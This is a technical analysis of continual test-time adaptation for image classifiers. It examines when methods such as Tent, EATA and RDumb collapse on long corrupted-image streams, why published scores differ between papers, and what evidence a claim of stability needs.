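A long stream gives errors time to accumulate, but length alone does not determine whether a model collapses. In the CoTTA paper's runs on CIFAR-100-C, Tent's average accuracy fell below the source model's within 90,000 images. Press and colleagues ran Tent for 100 million images on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same fifteen corruptions and image size, without a collapse.

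### Two null results on CIFAR-10-C

The stream used by Press and colleagues repeats the severity-5 corruptions about 667 times, which makes it 13 times as long as a CCC run (our calculation). Tent has no safeguard against collapse, so something about the images, the classes or the network must have prevented it.

They also ran Tent on a long version of CIFAR-10-C with gradual changes, but they claim only that its accuracy stayed above chance, which is 10%. A model can collapse long before its accuracy falls to chance, as Tent did on the gradual stream in the CoTTA paper.

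Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no decline on CIFAR-10-C either, over a stream of 256 batches. The stream goes through six corruptions at severity 5, with 32 batches of each, and then repeats the first two. Between the first and second visits, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur.

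The paper's main experiments use batches of 200, but it gives no batch size for this stream. The size was probably 64, because each visit to a corruption would then have 2,048 images, and every published accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 2,048. With batches of 200, a visit would have 6,400 images, and no whole number of correct answers gives the reported 72.46%. The whole stream therefore probably has about 16,400 images, and would have only 51,200 even with batches of 200. These image counts are calculated from the batch sizes.

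A stream this short can rule out only a very fast failure. In the paper's main tests at severity 5, Tent averages 81.4% accuracy and the source model 56.5%, so Tent would have had to lose roughly 25 points in 256 steps to collapse. Even on CIFAR-100-C, Tent collapsed only after about five times as many images as this stream probably has. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to the length they tested.

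Their result for EATA is even weaker evidence about stability, because EATA barely adapted. On Gaussian noise it scored 72.46% on both visits, the same as batch-norm adaptation. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the two methods differed by an average of 0.09 points.

Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filtering of unreliable samples, but EATA's filter for redundant samples may matter more. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between the model's prediction for that image and the average of earlier predictions exceeds a threshold, which Press and colleagues set to 0.05 for ImageNet. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√C. With 1,000 classes this is 0.03, so the image is kept, but with ten classes it is 0.32, so the image is skipped. The same threshold can therefore let EATA adapt on ImageNet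 but nearly stop it from adapting on CIFAR-10.

### Twenty visits to the hardest domains

Lim and colleagues instead built short streams from difficult domains. From ImageNet-C they kept only the four corruptions on which the source model's accuracy is below 10% (Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast). Each has 5,000 images, and the sequence repeats twenty times, for a total of 400,000 images. A second stream, from ImageNet-D109, repeats clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches in 109 classes. The source model scores below 50% on each of these styles.

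The table shows accuracy in per cent on the first and last visits. A dagger marks a score below the source model's.

| Method | Four corruptions, visit 1 | Visit 20 | Four styles, visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 3.1 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| ETA | 30.6 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| EATA | 31.3 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| CoTTA | 18.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| SAR | 24.4 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 33.1 |
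| PALM | 24.7 | 31.0 | 13.9† | 1.4† |
| ViDA | 3.1 | 2.8† | 0.01† | 0.01† |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| ROID + ASR | 35.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

On the four corruptions, 13 of the 14 methods tested were more accurate on the last visit than on the first. The exception, ViDA, hardly adapted. EATA's accuracy rose five points over 400,000 images of these corruptions. On the recurring stream of all fifteen corruptions, EATA had already collapsed after about as many images, though that test used a different code base.

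Selecting hard corruptions in this way makes collapse harder to detect because it lowers the threshold to 3.1% accuracy. ETA could lose nine tenths of its accuracy and still be above that threshold. The selection also leaves out corruptions such as brightness, where the source model does well and a damaged model would soon do worse than it.

It also changes other features of the stream. Three of the four corruptions are types of noise, so what a model learns on one probably helps on the next. Each corruption also returns after only 15,000 images of the others, compared with 70,000 in a cycle of fifteen corruptions.

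A corruption can be easy to adapt to even when the source model scores low on it. On the first visit to these four corruptions, ETA is already ten times as accurate as the source model. With RDumb's resets, which keep changes to the model from accumulating for long, ETA averages 34.3% on a version of this stream with irregular timing but only 9.8% on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues present the stream as prone to collapse, yet in an appendix they describe it as easy to adapt to.

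Even so, ETA's accuracy falls slightly, from 36.8% on the fifth visit to about a point lower on the twentieth. By linear extrapolation, it would take about 500 more visits to fall to the source model's accuracy, but TRIBE failed suddenly after a slow decline, so such forecasts may be unreliable.

The four styles produce more decline. ETA, SAR and RoTTA each lose between 5 and 8 points from the first visit to the last but stay above the source model. ETA loses about four fifths of its initial gain (calculated). PALM and ViDA are below the source model from the start. ViDA's accuracy of 0.01% is far below the 0.9% expected from guessing among 109 classes, which suggests a fault in the set-up rather than ordinary drift.

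Lim and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of classes might explain the decline, because predictions can become lopsided more easily. But the two streams also differ in their images, the kind of change and the source model's accuracy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

### Measuring how concentrated predictions are

ASR's warning sign is the concentration of the predictions in a batch. With p(c) as the probability that the batch's average scores give to class c, the concentration is

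C = Σ p(c) ln p(c),

which is entropy with the sign reversed. It is highest, at zero, when one class has all the probability. With four classes, equal probabilities give −1.39, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give −0.17. On ImageNet the lowest possible value is −ln 1,000 = −6.91.

A reset happens only when C exceeds a running average. For a ResNet-50, that average starts at −6.21, the concentration of 500 equally likely classes. For ViT-B-16, it starts at +0.69, which is above any possible value of C, so no reset can happen until the average falls (calculated from the published settings).

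Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy, measured with ETA on CCC-Hard. The sign is wrong for their formula. A larger C means more concentrated predictions, so a positive correlation would mean that ETA tends to be more accurate when it predicts fewer classes. If concentrated predictions accompany low accuracy, the correlation should be about −0.88. They probably used ordinary entropy instead of C or reported only the absolute value of the correlation.

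With the sign corrected, the link is plausible. The researchers tracked ten classes through a CCC-Hard run. ETA predicted a variety of them at first, but the variety then dropped abruptly until it predicted none of the ten. The correlation also stays fairly strong, with a magnitude of 0.77, without the largest tenth of the scores.

The correlation ignores the order of the batches, so it does not show that concentration rises before accuracy falls. ETA's mean accuracy on CCC-Hard is only 0.3%, so most of the data must come from a model that has already failed. The correlation may mainly reflect the difference between working and collapsed models, which is easier to detect than an approaching collapse.

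C also jumps at some of the boundaries between corruptions in CIN-C, which triggers resets there. In a test on CIN-C with balanced batches, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets but improved accuracy. Resets can therefore improve ASR's accuracy even when it hasn't detected a collapse, so its good scores are only indirect evidence that C detects collapse.

### Collapse on data that never change

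Press and colleagues built a toy classifier that collapses even though its data stay the same. The data are points in a plane from two equally common classes, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). To imitate a corruption, they rotated the points by 20 degrees and added random noise, mostly in a direction nearly perpendicular to the line between the classes.

The model has a batch-normalisation layer with a scale for each of the two coordinates, followed by a linear layer. The model is first trained on clean points. Tent then updates only the two scales for 60,000 steps, using all 300,000 corrupted points at each step.

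Two runs differ only in the variance of the noise along its main direction, which is 4 in one and 25 in the other. Accuracy improves at first in both. It then levels off at a high value in the run with variance 4, but in the run with variance 25 the model moves past the settings that classify well and loses accuracy.

Noise can make a prediction more confident. Suppose the model adds a signal of +1, which points to the right class, to noise of −5 (invented figures, leaving out normalisation). The noise initially has no weight, so the score is 1, the right class gets a probability of 73%, and the entropy is 0.58. If the noise gets full weight, the score becomes −4, the wrong class gets 98%, and the entropy drops to 0.09. Entropy minimisation therefore favours giving the noise full weight.

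Each step uses the same balanced set of points, so changing corruptions, correlated labels or unlucky batches cannot be causing this model's collapse. They may still speed up collapse on real streams, but entropy minimisation can cause collapse without them. The toy model also shows why short tests are misleading, since both runs look successful at first.

ASR's concentration measure would not detect this collapse. The points are symmetric about the origin, and the model's boundary always passes through it, so each class always gets half of the predictions. The average score is zero, which gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the concentration stays at its minimum while accuracy falls (our calculation).

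The toy model's scales keep growing during adaptation. Press and colleagues found the same growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 running ETA on CCC-Medium, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. They infer that a penalty on the weights is not enough to prevent collapse. Weight size is a poor warning sign because the growth appears so late, but a penalty acts from the first step and could still help before any growth is visible.

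### A constant error rate is not enough

Hoang and colleagues use a toy model to describe prediction collapse. The data are points on a line from two equally common classes, 0 and 1, with means of 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1. The model keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class. It assigns each new point to the likelier class and moves that class's estimates towards the points assigned to it, much as a mean teacher's weights move towards its student's.

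Let ε be the share of points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Hoang and colleagues call this the false negative rate, a name that usually means the share of class 1 that the model labels 0. Their analysis assumes that points labelled 1 are always right, so only the estimated mean of class 0 drifts. Its expected distance d from the other class's true mean follows

d(t) = [1 − ηp/(1 − ε)] d(t−1) + ηpD,

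where η is the update rate, p the share of class 0 in the data, and D the distance between the true means. (Their theorem gives an upper bound, which is exact in this case.)

Here D is 2 and p is 0.5. If ε stays at 0.1, the distance shrinks from 2 to (1 − ε)D = 1.8 and stops there. The estimated mean has moved from 0 to 0.2, which is the average of the points labelled 0 when a tenth of them come from class 1. The model still assigns about 44% of the points to class 1, so it has not collapsed.

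At a constant error rate, the update rate affects only the speed of the drift. The drift is half complete after about 25 steps with η = 0.05 and after about 250 with η = 0.005, and it ends at 1.8 in both cases.

The mean drifts further only if the error rate keeps rising. The rate must exceed 25% to bring the distance below 1.5 and 40% to bring it below 1.2. Collapse is complete at a distance of 1, when the model labels every point 0 and half of those labels are wrong. All these figures come from arithmetic.

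Hoang and colleagues give a condition for collapse that requires ε to stay above 1 − d/D. A constant ε of 10% meets this requirement at every step, because the distance d approaches 1.8 without reaching it, yet the model does not collapse. Their second requirement, that ε rise to the share of class 1 in the data, is therefore essential. But they prove that reaching this level is equivalent to collapse, so the algebra describes how the model collapses without explaining why its errors increase.

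Their simulation, which uses 6,000 points in batches of ten with η = 0.05, suggests an explanation. At each step, it changes 10% of the correct class-1 labels to 0. Because the classes also overlap, ε starts at about 22% (calculated) rather than 10%, and then rises. As the estimate for class 0 moves and widens, it takes in more points from class 1, which pull it further in the same direction until the two clusters merge.

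Without the changed labels, the model still starts with about 16% of its class-0 labels wrong, but it stays stable. It mislabels each class equally often. In this model, errors that favour one class seem more likely to cause collapse than errors in general.

### Which factors have been changed on their own

Comparisons between different streams usually change several things at once. The table lists the closest available test of each factor.

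| Factor | Comparison | Did anything else change? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the noise | Toy classifier of Press and colleagues | No |
| Label order | CIN-C with independent and correlated labels, in Lim and colleagues | No, but the change may be slight |
| Timing of the corruptions | Fixed and irregular cycles of four corruptions, in Lim and colleagues | Very little |
| Update rate | PeTTA with and without adaptive teacher updates, in Hoang and colleagues | The rate also varies during the run |
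| Difficulty of real images | The three levels of CCC | Yes: corruption types and length of transitions |
| Number of classes | CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | Yes: photographs and trained networks |

The evidence is mixed on how the number of classes affects collapse. Press and colleagues take Tent's stability on CIFAR-10-C as a reason to test on ImageNet, whereas Lim and colleagues suspect that fewer classes bring collapse on sooner. Tent's failure on CIFAR-100-C is consistent with more classes bringing it on sooner, but CIFAR-100 also has different photographs and a different source model. A cleaner experiment would restrict one ImageNet classifier and its test images to 10, 100 or all 1,000 classes and keep the corruptions and the number of steps the same. Filters such as EATA's would need rescaling to the number of classes, or the test would partly measure the filter's effect.

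Difficulty clearly matters in the toy classifier. On CCC, ETA stays above the source model on Easy and fails on Hard, as expected if harder images cause more wrong updates. But the levels also differ in how long each transition lasts, how often both corruptions are strong, and probably which corruptions they include.

Methods can also do worse than the source model on easy images. In separate runs of 50 batches on CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that each of their three methods fell below the source model on six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly at low severity. The source model was already at least about 90% accurate on these conditions, which left little room for improvement. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.1 points of accuracy and batch-norm adaptation lost 0.8, so most of Tent's loss comes from the new batch-norm statistics rather than accumulated updates.

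Lim and colleagues changed the label order on CIN-C and found almost no effect. ETA scored 43.6% either way, and none of the 14 methods' scores changed by more than 0.7 points. This seems to contradict the immediate failures on correlated CIFAR-10-C streams. However, they used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which may bunch ImageNet's 1,000 classes only slightly, so the result is only weak evidence about batches that contain just one or two classes.

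The timing of the changes also made little difference on the four hard corruptions. With irregular durations and faster switching, ETA still improved over twenty visits, to 35.1% in one version and 34.6% in another, compared with 35.8% on the regular cycle. Timing may matter more on CCC-Hard. For one order of corruptions, ETA's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 1.8% when the changes became irregular, slightly above the source model's usual score. But those changes were also slower on average, so either the irregularity or the slower pace could have caused the rise.

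The best evidence on the update rate comes from the ablation of PeTTA. Adding the adaptive teacher updates to the adaptive penalty lowered the mean error over twenty visits from 92.7% to 75.7% on ImageNet-C and from 55.0% to 41.4% on CIFAR-100-C. Because PeTTA lowers the rate when the model is at risk of collapse, the experiment does not show what a constant lower rate would do. The Gaussian model suggests that a constant lower rate would delay the drift without changing where the drift ends, as long as the error rate stays constant.

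Changing the batch size doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates, because smaller batches mean more updates per image but also noisier normalisation statistics. On one CCC-Easy run, ROID's accuracy was 16.9% with four images per batch and 0.13% with two, compared with its usual accuracy of about 50% with 64. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent scored 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha point out that finding the cause would require changing the number of gradient steps independently of the batch size.

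## Why long-stream scores differ between papers

RDumb, which resets the model at regular intervals, reaches 38.9% accuracy on CCC-Medium in the original paper by Press and colleagues, but only 25% (reported as 75% error) in the PeTTA paper by Hoang and colleagues. The source model's accuracy is about 17% in both papers, so harder images are unlikely to explain the gap.

### Two methods called RDumb

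| | Press and colleagues | Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying method | ETA | RoTTA |
| Reset interval | 1,000 steps of 64 images | 1,000 images |
| Resets per million images (arithmetic) | about 16 | 1,000 |
| Optimiser and learning rate | SGD, 0.00025 | Adam, 0.001 (the paper's default) |
| Test | nine runs of 7.5 million images | one run of 5.1 million images |

Hoang and colleagues say in a footnote that their interval T counts images, "following the notation" of the RDumb paper, but in that paper T counts adaptation steps. They do count images in their experiments, since their interval of 150,000 on CIFAR-10-C matches the number of images in one visit and, they say, produces 20 resets in 20 visits. Their version of RDumb therefore resets after about 16 steps, 64 times as often as the original.

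Sixteen steps are too few for much adaptation. ETA needs about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, and the shortest reset interval that Press and colleagues tried was 125 steps. RoTTA's mean teacher changes even more slowly. At the update rate of 0.001 that Hoang and colleagues give, the teacher still consists of about 98% source weights at the reset (0.999^16 ≈ 0.98). Hoang and colleagues' 25% is even below the 27.9% that Press and colleagues measured for batch-norm adaptation, which trains no weights.

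Hoang and colleagues chose RoTTA as the base because their recurring stream has correlated labels. That reason doesn't apply to CCC, where the labels are independent, as they note in the same appendix.

### The other intervals

On the recurring streams, Hoang and colleagues also tried resetting after each domain and after each complete visit. The table gives the error in per cent on visit 20. For DomainNet, the middle interval is the average domain length.

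| Task | Every 1,000 images | Every domain | Every visit | PeTTA, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 32.4 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 36.5 | 43.6 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 73.1 | 71.9 | 67.5 | 60.2 |

They conclude that the best interval varies between datasets, and the CIFAR-100-C results support this. They also say that resetting after each visit requires knowledge an operator would not have. But a visit to ImageNet-C lasts 75,000 images, or about 1,170 steps, close to the 1,000 steps that Press and colleagues fixed in advance without that knowledge.

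Moving from 1,000 images to this longer interval lowers the error on ImageNet-C by 5.6 points. If the effect were the same on CCC, their version of RDumb would reach about 31% accuracy, and the wrong unit would explain less than half of the 14-point gap. The rest would come from the underlying method and its settings.

### What the re-run supports

Lim and colleagues ran ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps and got 39.4% on CCC-Medium, which supports the original score. They did not test RoTTA with a reset every 1,000 images, so the 25% may also be correct, but for a different method.

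The choice of stream cannot explain much of the gap. Hoang and colleagues used a single CCC-Medium stream at the fastest speed. The nine original runs have a spread of 1.4 points. If this is a standard deviation, every run must be within about 4 points of the mean, so the worst scored at least about 35% (our calculation).

Another result suggests that the underlying method is the cause. Lim and colleagues also added RDumb's resets to PeTTA, which uses RoTTA's memory and normalisation, and got only 22.4% on Medium. But PeTTA without resets scored 22.6% in the same code, compared with 36% in its own paper. By the same reasoning about spreads, the choice of stream has too small an effect to explain that difference either. The two implementations of PeTTA must differ, which weakens this result as evidence about RoTTA.

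The discrepancy changes the ranking of the methods. Hoang and colleagues report that PeTTA beats RDumb by 11 points on CCC, but PeTTA's score of 36% is slightly below the average for the original RDumb. Their claim that PeTTA is always better than RDumb holds only for their own version of RDumb.

### Shorter runs under the same name

Mishra tested RDumb++ on CCC-Medium runs of only one million images. He calls these "1M-step streams", which again confuses images with steps.

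RDumb scores 41.6% in these runs, 2.7 points more than the 38.9% in the original paper, even though the source model does slightly worse (16.8% against 17.3%). The best version of RDumb++ scores 44.2%. Its lead over RDumb is 2.6 points in the same runs, but would appear to be 5.3 points against the originally published score.

Cutting a run short also changes which corruptions it includes. At the slowest speed, a short run has only about six transitions, so it typically includes at most seven types of corruption. In the short runs, RDumb scores 37.4% at the fastest speed, 42.7% at the middle one and 44.7% at the slowest. Differences that large would produce a spread of at least 3.1 points across nine runs (our calculation), but the spread in the full-length runs was 1.4. Some of the apparent effect of speed in the short runs may therefore come from which corruptions happened to appear.

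A short run can also make a failing method look successful. In the CCC test by Hoang and colleagues, RoTTA averages 5% accuracy over 5.1 million images. We estimate from their interval errors that it averaged about 21% over the first million, which is above the source model's 17%.

### Two ways to compute EATA's penalty

The penalty that EATA adds to ETA's loss is

β Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ its source value, Fᵢ its estimated importance and β the overall strength. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the loss responds to each weight and is estimated from squared gradients on sample images.

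The official code takes its sample from clean photographs, but Press and colleagues took theirs from the start of the test stream, so their penalty depends on the stream's first images. At CCC's middle speed, the 2,000 images they used all have the same corruption at the same severity.

Because of this difference, the same β may also not suit both versions. If the squared gradients were four times as large on corrupted images (an invented figure), the same β would produce a pull four times as strong. The scores from Lim and colleagues are slight evidence of such a difference. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

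| Version of EATA | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, β = 2,000 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Press and colleagues, β = 100 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 3.8 |
| Lim and colleagues | 47.8 | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |

Lowering β raised accuracy on CIN-C and CCC-Medium and reduced it on CCC-Hard. The re-run's scores differ from the original's in the same directions, so its penalty may be weaker. This is only a guess, because the code bases may differ in other ways. Running both importance estimates in one code base, with everything else fixed, would show whether this explains the difference.

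### Settings chosen on the test

Tuning a TTA method's settings requires labels, which are not available in use, so researchers have to choose the settings beforehand. A score on a stream means less if they chose the settings using that stream's labels.

Press and colleagues chose RDumb's reset interval on held-out corruptions, but they kept EATA's β at 2,000 because it averaged 30.8% on CCC itself, against 29.3% for β = 100. Although EATA had the advantage of a setting checked on the test benchmark, it scored below RDumb, which averaged 32.6%. Press and colleagues also found that a stricter uncertainty threshold would have raised RDumb's average to 33.1%, but they kept the standard threshold for the main results.

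Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on at most 375,000 images from a CCC-Hard run (arithmetic). The sample is small but comes from the same generator as the test.

Mishra compared settings for RDumb++ on CCC-Medium itself. When he compared soft resets, an equal mixture of source and adapted weights scored 44.3%, but neither soft version averages more than 41.7% in his main results. He doesn't explain the difference, which is as large as the lead he claims over RDumb. The tuning may have used fewer or different runs.

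### What an average conceals

Suppose two methods process 7.5 million images, on which the source model's accuracy stays at 17%. The accuracy figures are invented and given in per cent.

| Images processed (millions) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1.5 | 30 | 50 |
| 1.5–3 | 30 | 45 |
| 3–4.5 | 30 | 35 |
| 4.5–6 | 30 | 15 |
| 6–7.5 | 30 | 5 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 |

Both methods beat the source model by 13 points on average, but B has collapsed by the fourth stretch. In a test of 1.5 million images, B would have been ahead by 20 points. The final score alone would also mislead an operator who plans to restart the model after 4.5 million images, because B averages 43% up to that point. Only the whole curve shows both the collapse and B's accuracy before a planned restart. TRIBE's late decline on the recurring streams is a real example of the mean looking good for a long time.

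Averaging over runs can also hide large differences between them. SLR's accuracy on CCC-Easy is 22.2%, with a spread of 18.4 points over nine runs. By calculation, five runs at 38.7% and four at 1.6% would give almost exactly those figures, but nine evenly spaced scores could not, because the lowest would have to be negative. The mean may therefore not be close to any run's score. This matters to an operator because a method that fails completely in four runs out of nine is very different from one that is always mediocre.

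If several runs drop suddenly at different times, their average declines gradually, so there appears to be a warning period in the plotted average that no single run had.

Averages over benchmarks can hide a collapse. In the overall results of Press and colleagues, ETA averages 25.8% over five tests, above the source model's 20.5%, although ETA scores close to zero on two of them.

### What a claim of stability needs

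A method is stable for N steps if its accuracy stays above the source model's throughout those steps. Checking this requires both accuracies for each run, measured over the same stretches of the stream. Stretches of 1,000 steps are long enough, because with 64 images per step and an accuracy near 17%, the sampling error is only about 0.15 points (arithmetic). Better still, researchers could publish the number of correct predictions in each batch, which would let readers compute the mean accuracy, the endpoint accuracy or the moment of collapse. The file would be small, since a full CCC run has about 117,000 batches.

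The number of runs also limits the claim. If a method had a 28% chance of collapsing in any given run, nine independent runs would still all avoid collapse about 5% of the time. CCC's nine runs share three corruption orders, so they are probably less informative than nine independent ones. PeTTA's result on CCC comes from one run, which shows that the method can remain stable there but is little evidence of how often it would.

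Readers also need to know exactly which stream a paper used. Hoang and colleagues set a good example by reporting the target accuracy, speed and random seed of their CCC run. Papers should give the stream's length in both images and steps, along with the batch size, because two of the papers discussed here mixed up the units.

A paper should state its method's underlying loss, optimiser and learning rate, what each reset restores, and any source images used. Press and colleagues name two optimisers for RDumb, Adam in the method definition and SGD in the experimental settings, so even a careful reader could implement the wrong version. The paper should also say which labelled images the researchers used to choose the settings, and how many alternatives they tried.

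Matching the source model's published accuracy is a useful check on the stream, but it doesn't test the adaptation code. Both RDumb papers matched that accuracy, yet their scores still differed by 14 points. Researchers should therefore also reproduce a known adaptive baseline, starting with batch-norm adaptation, which has few settings to get wrong. Reproducing the original RDumb would then test the optimiser, loss and reset schedule together. If either score is far from the published one, researchers should explain the difference before using the new code to rank methods.
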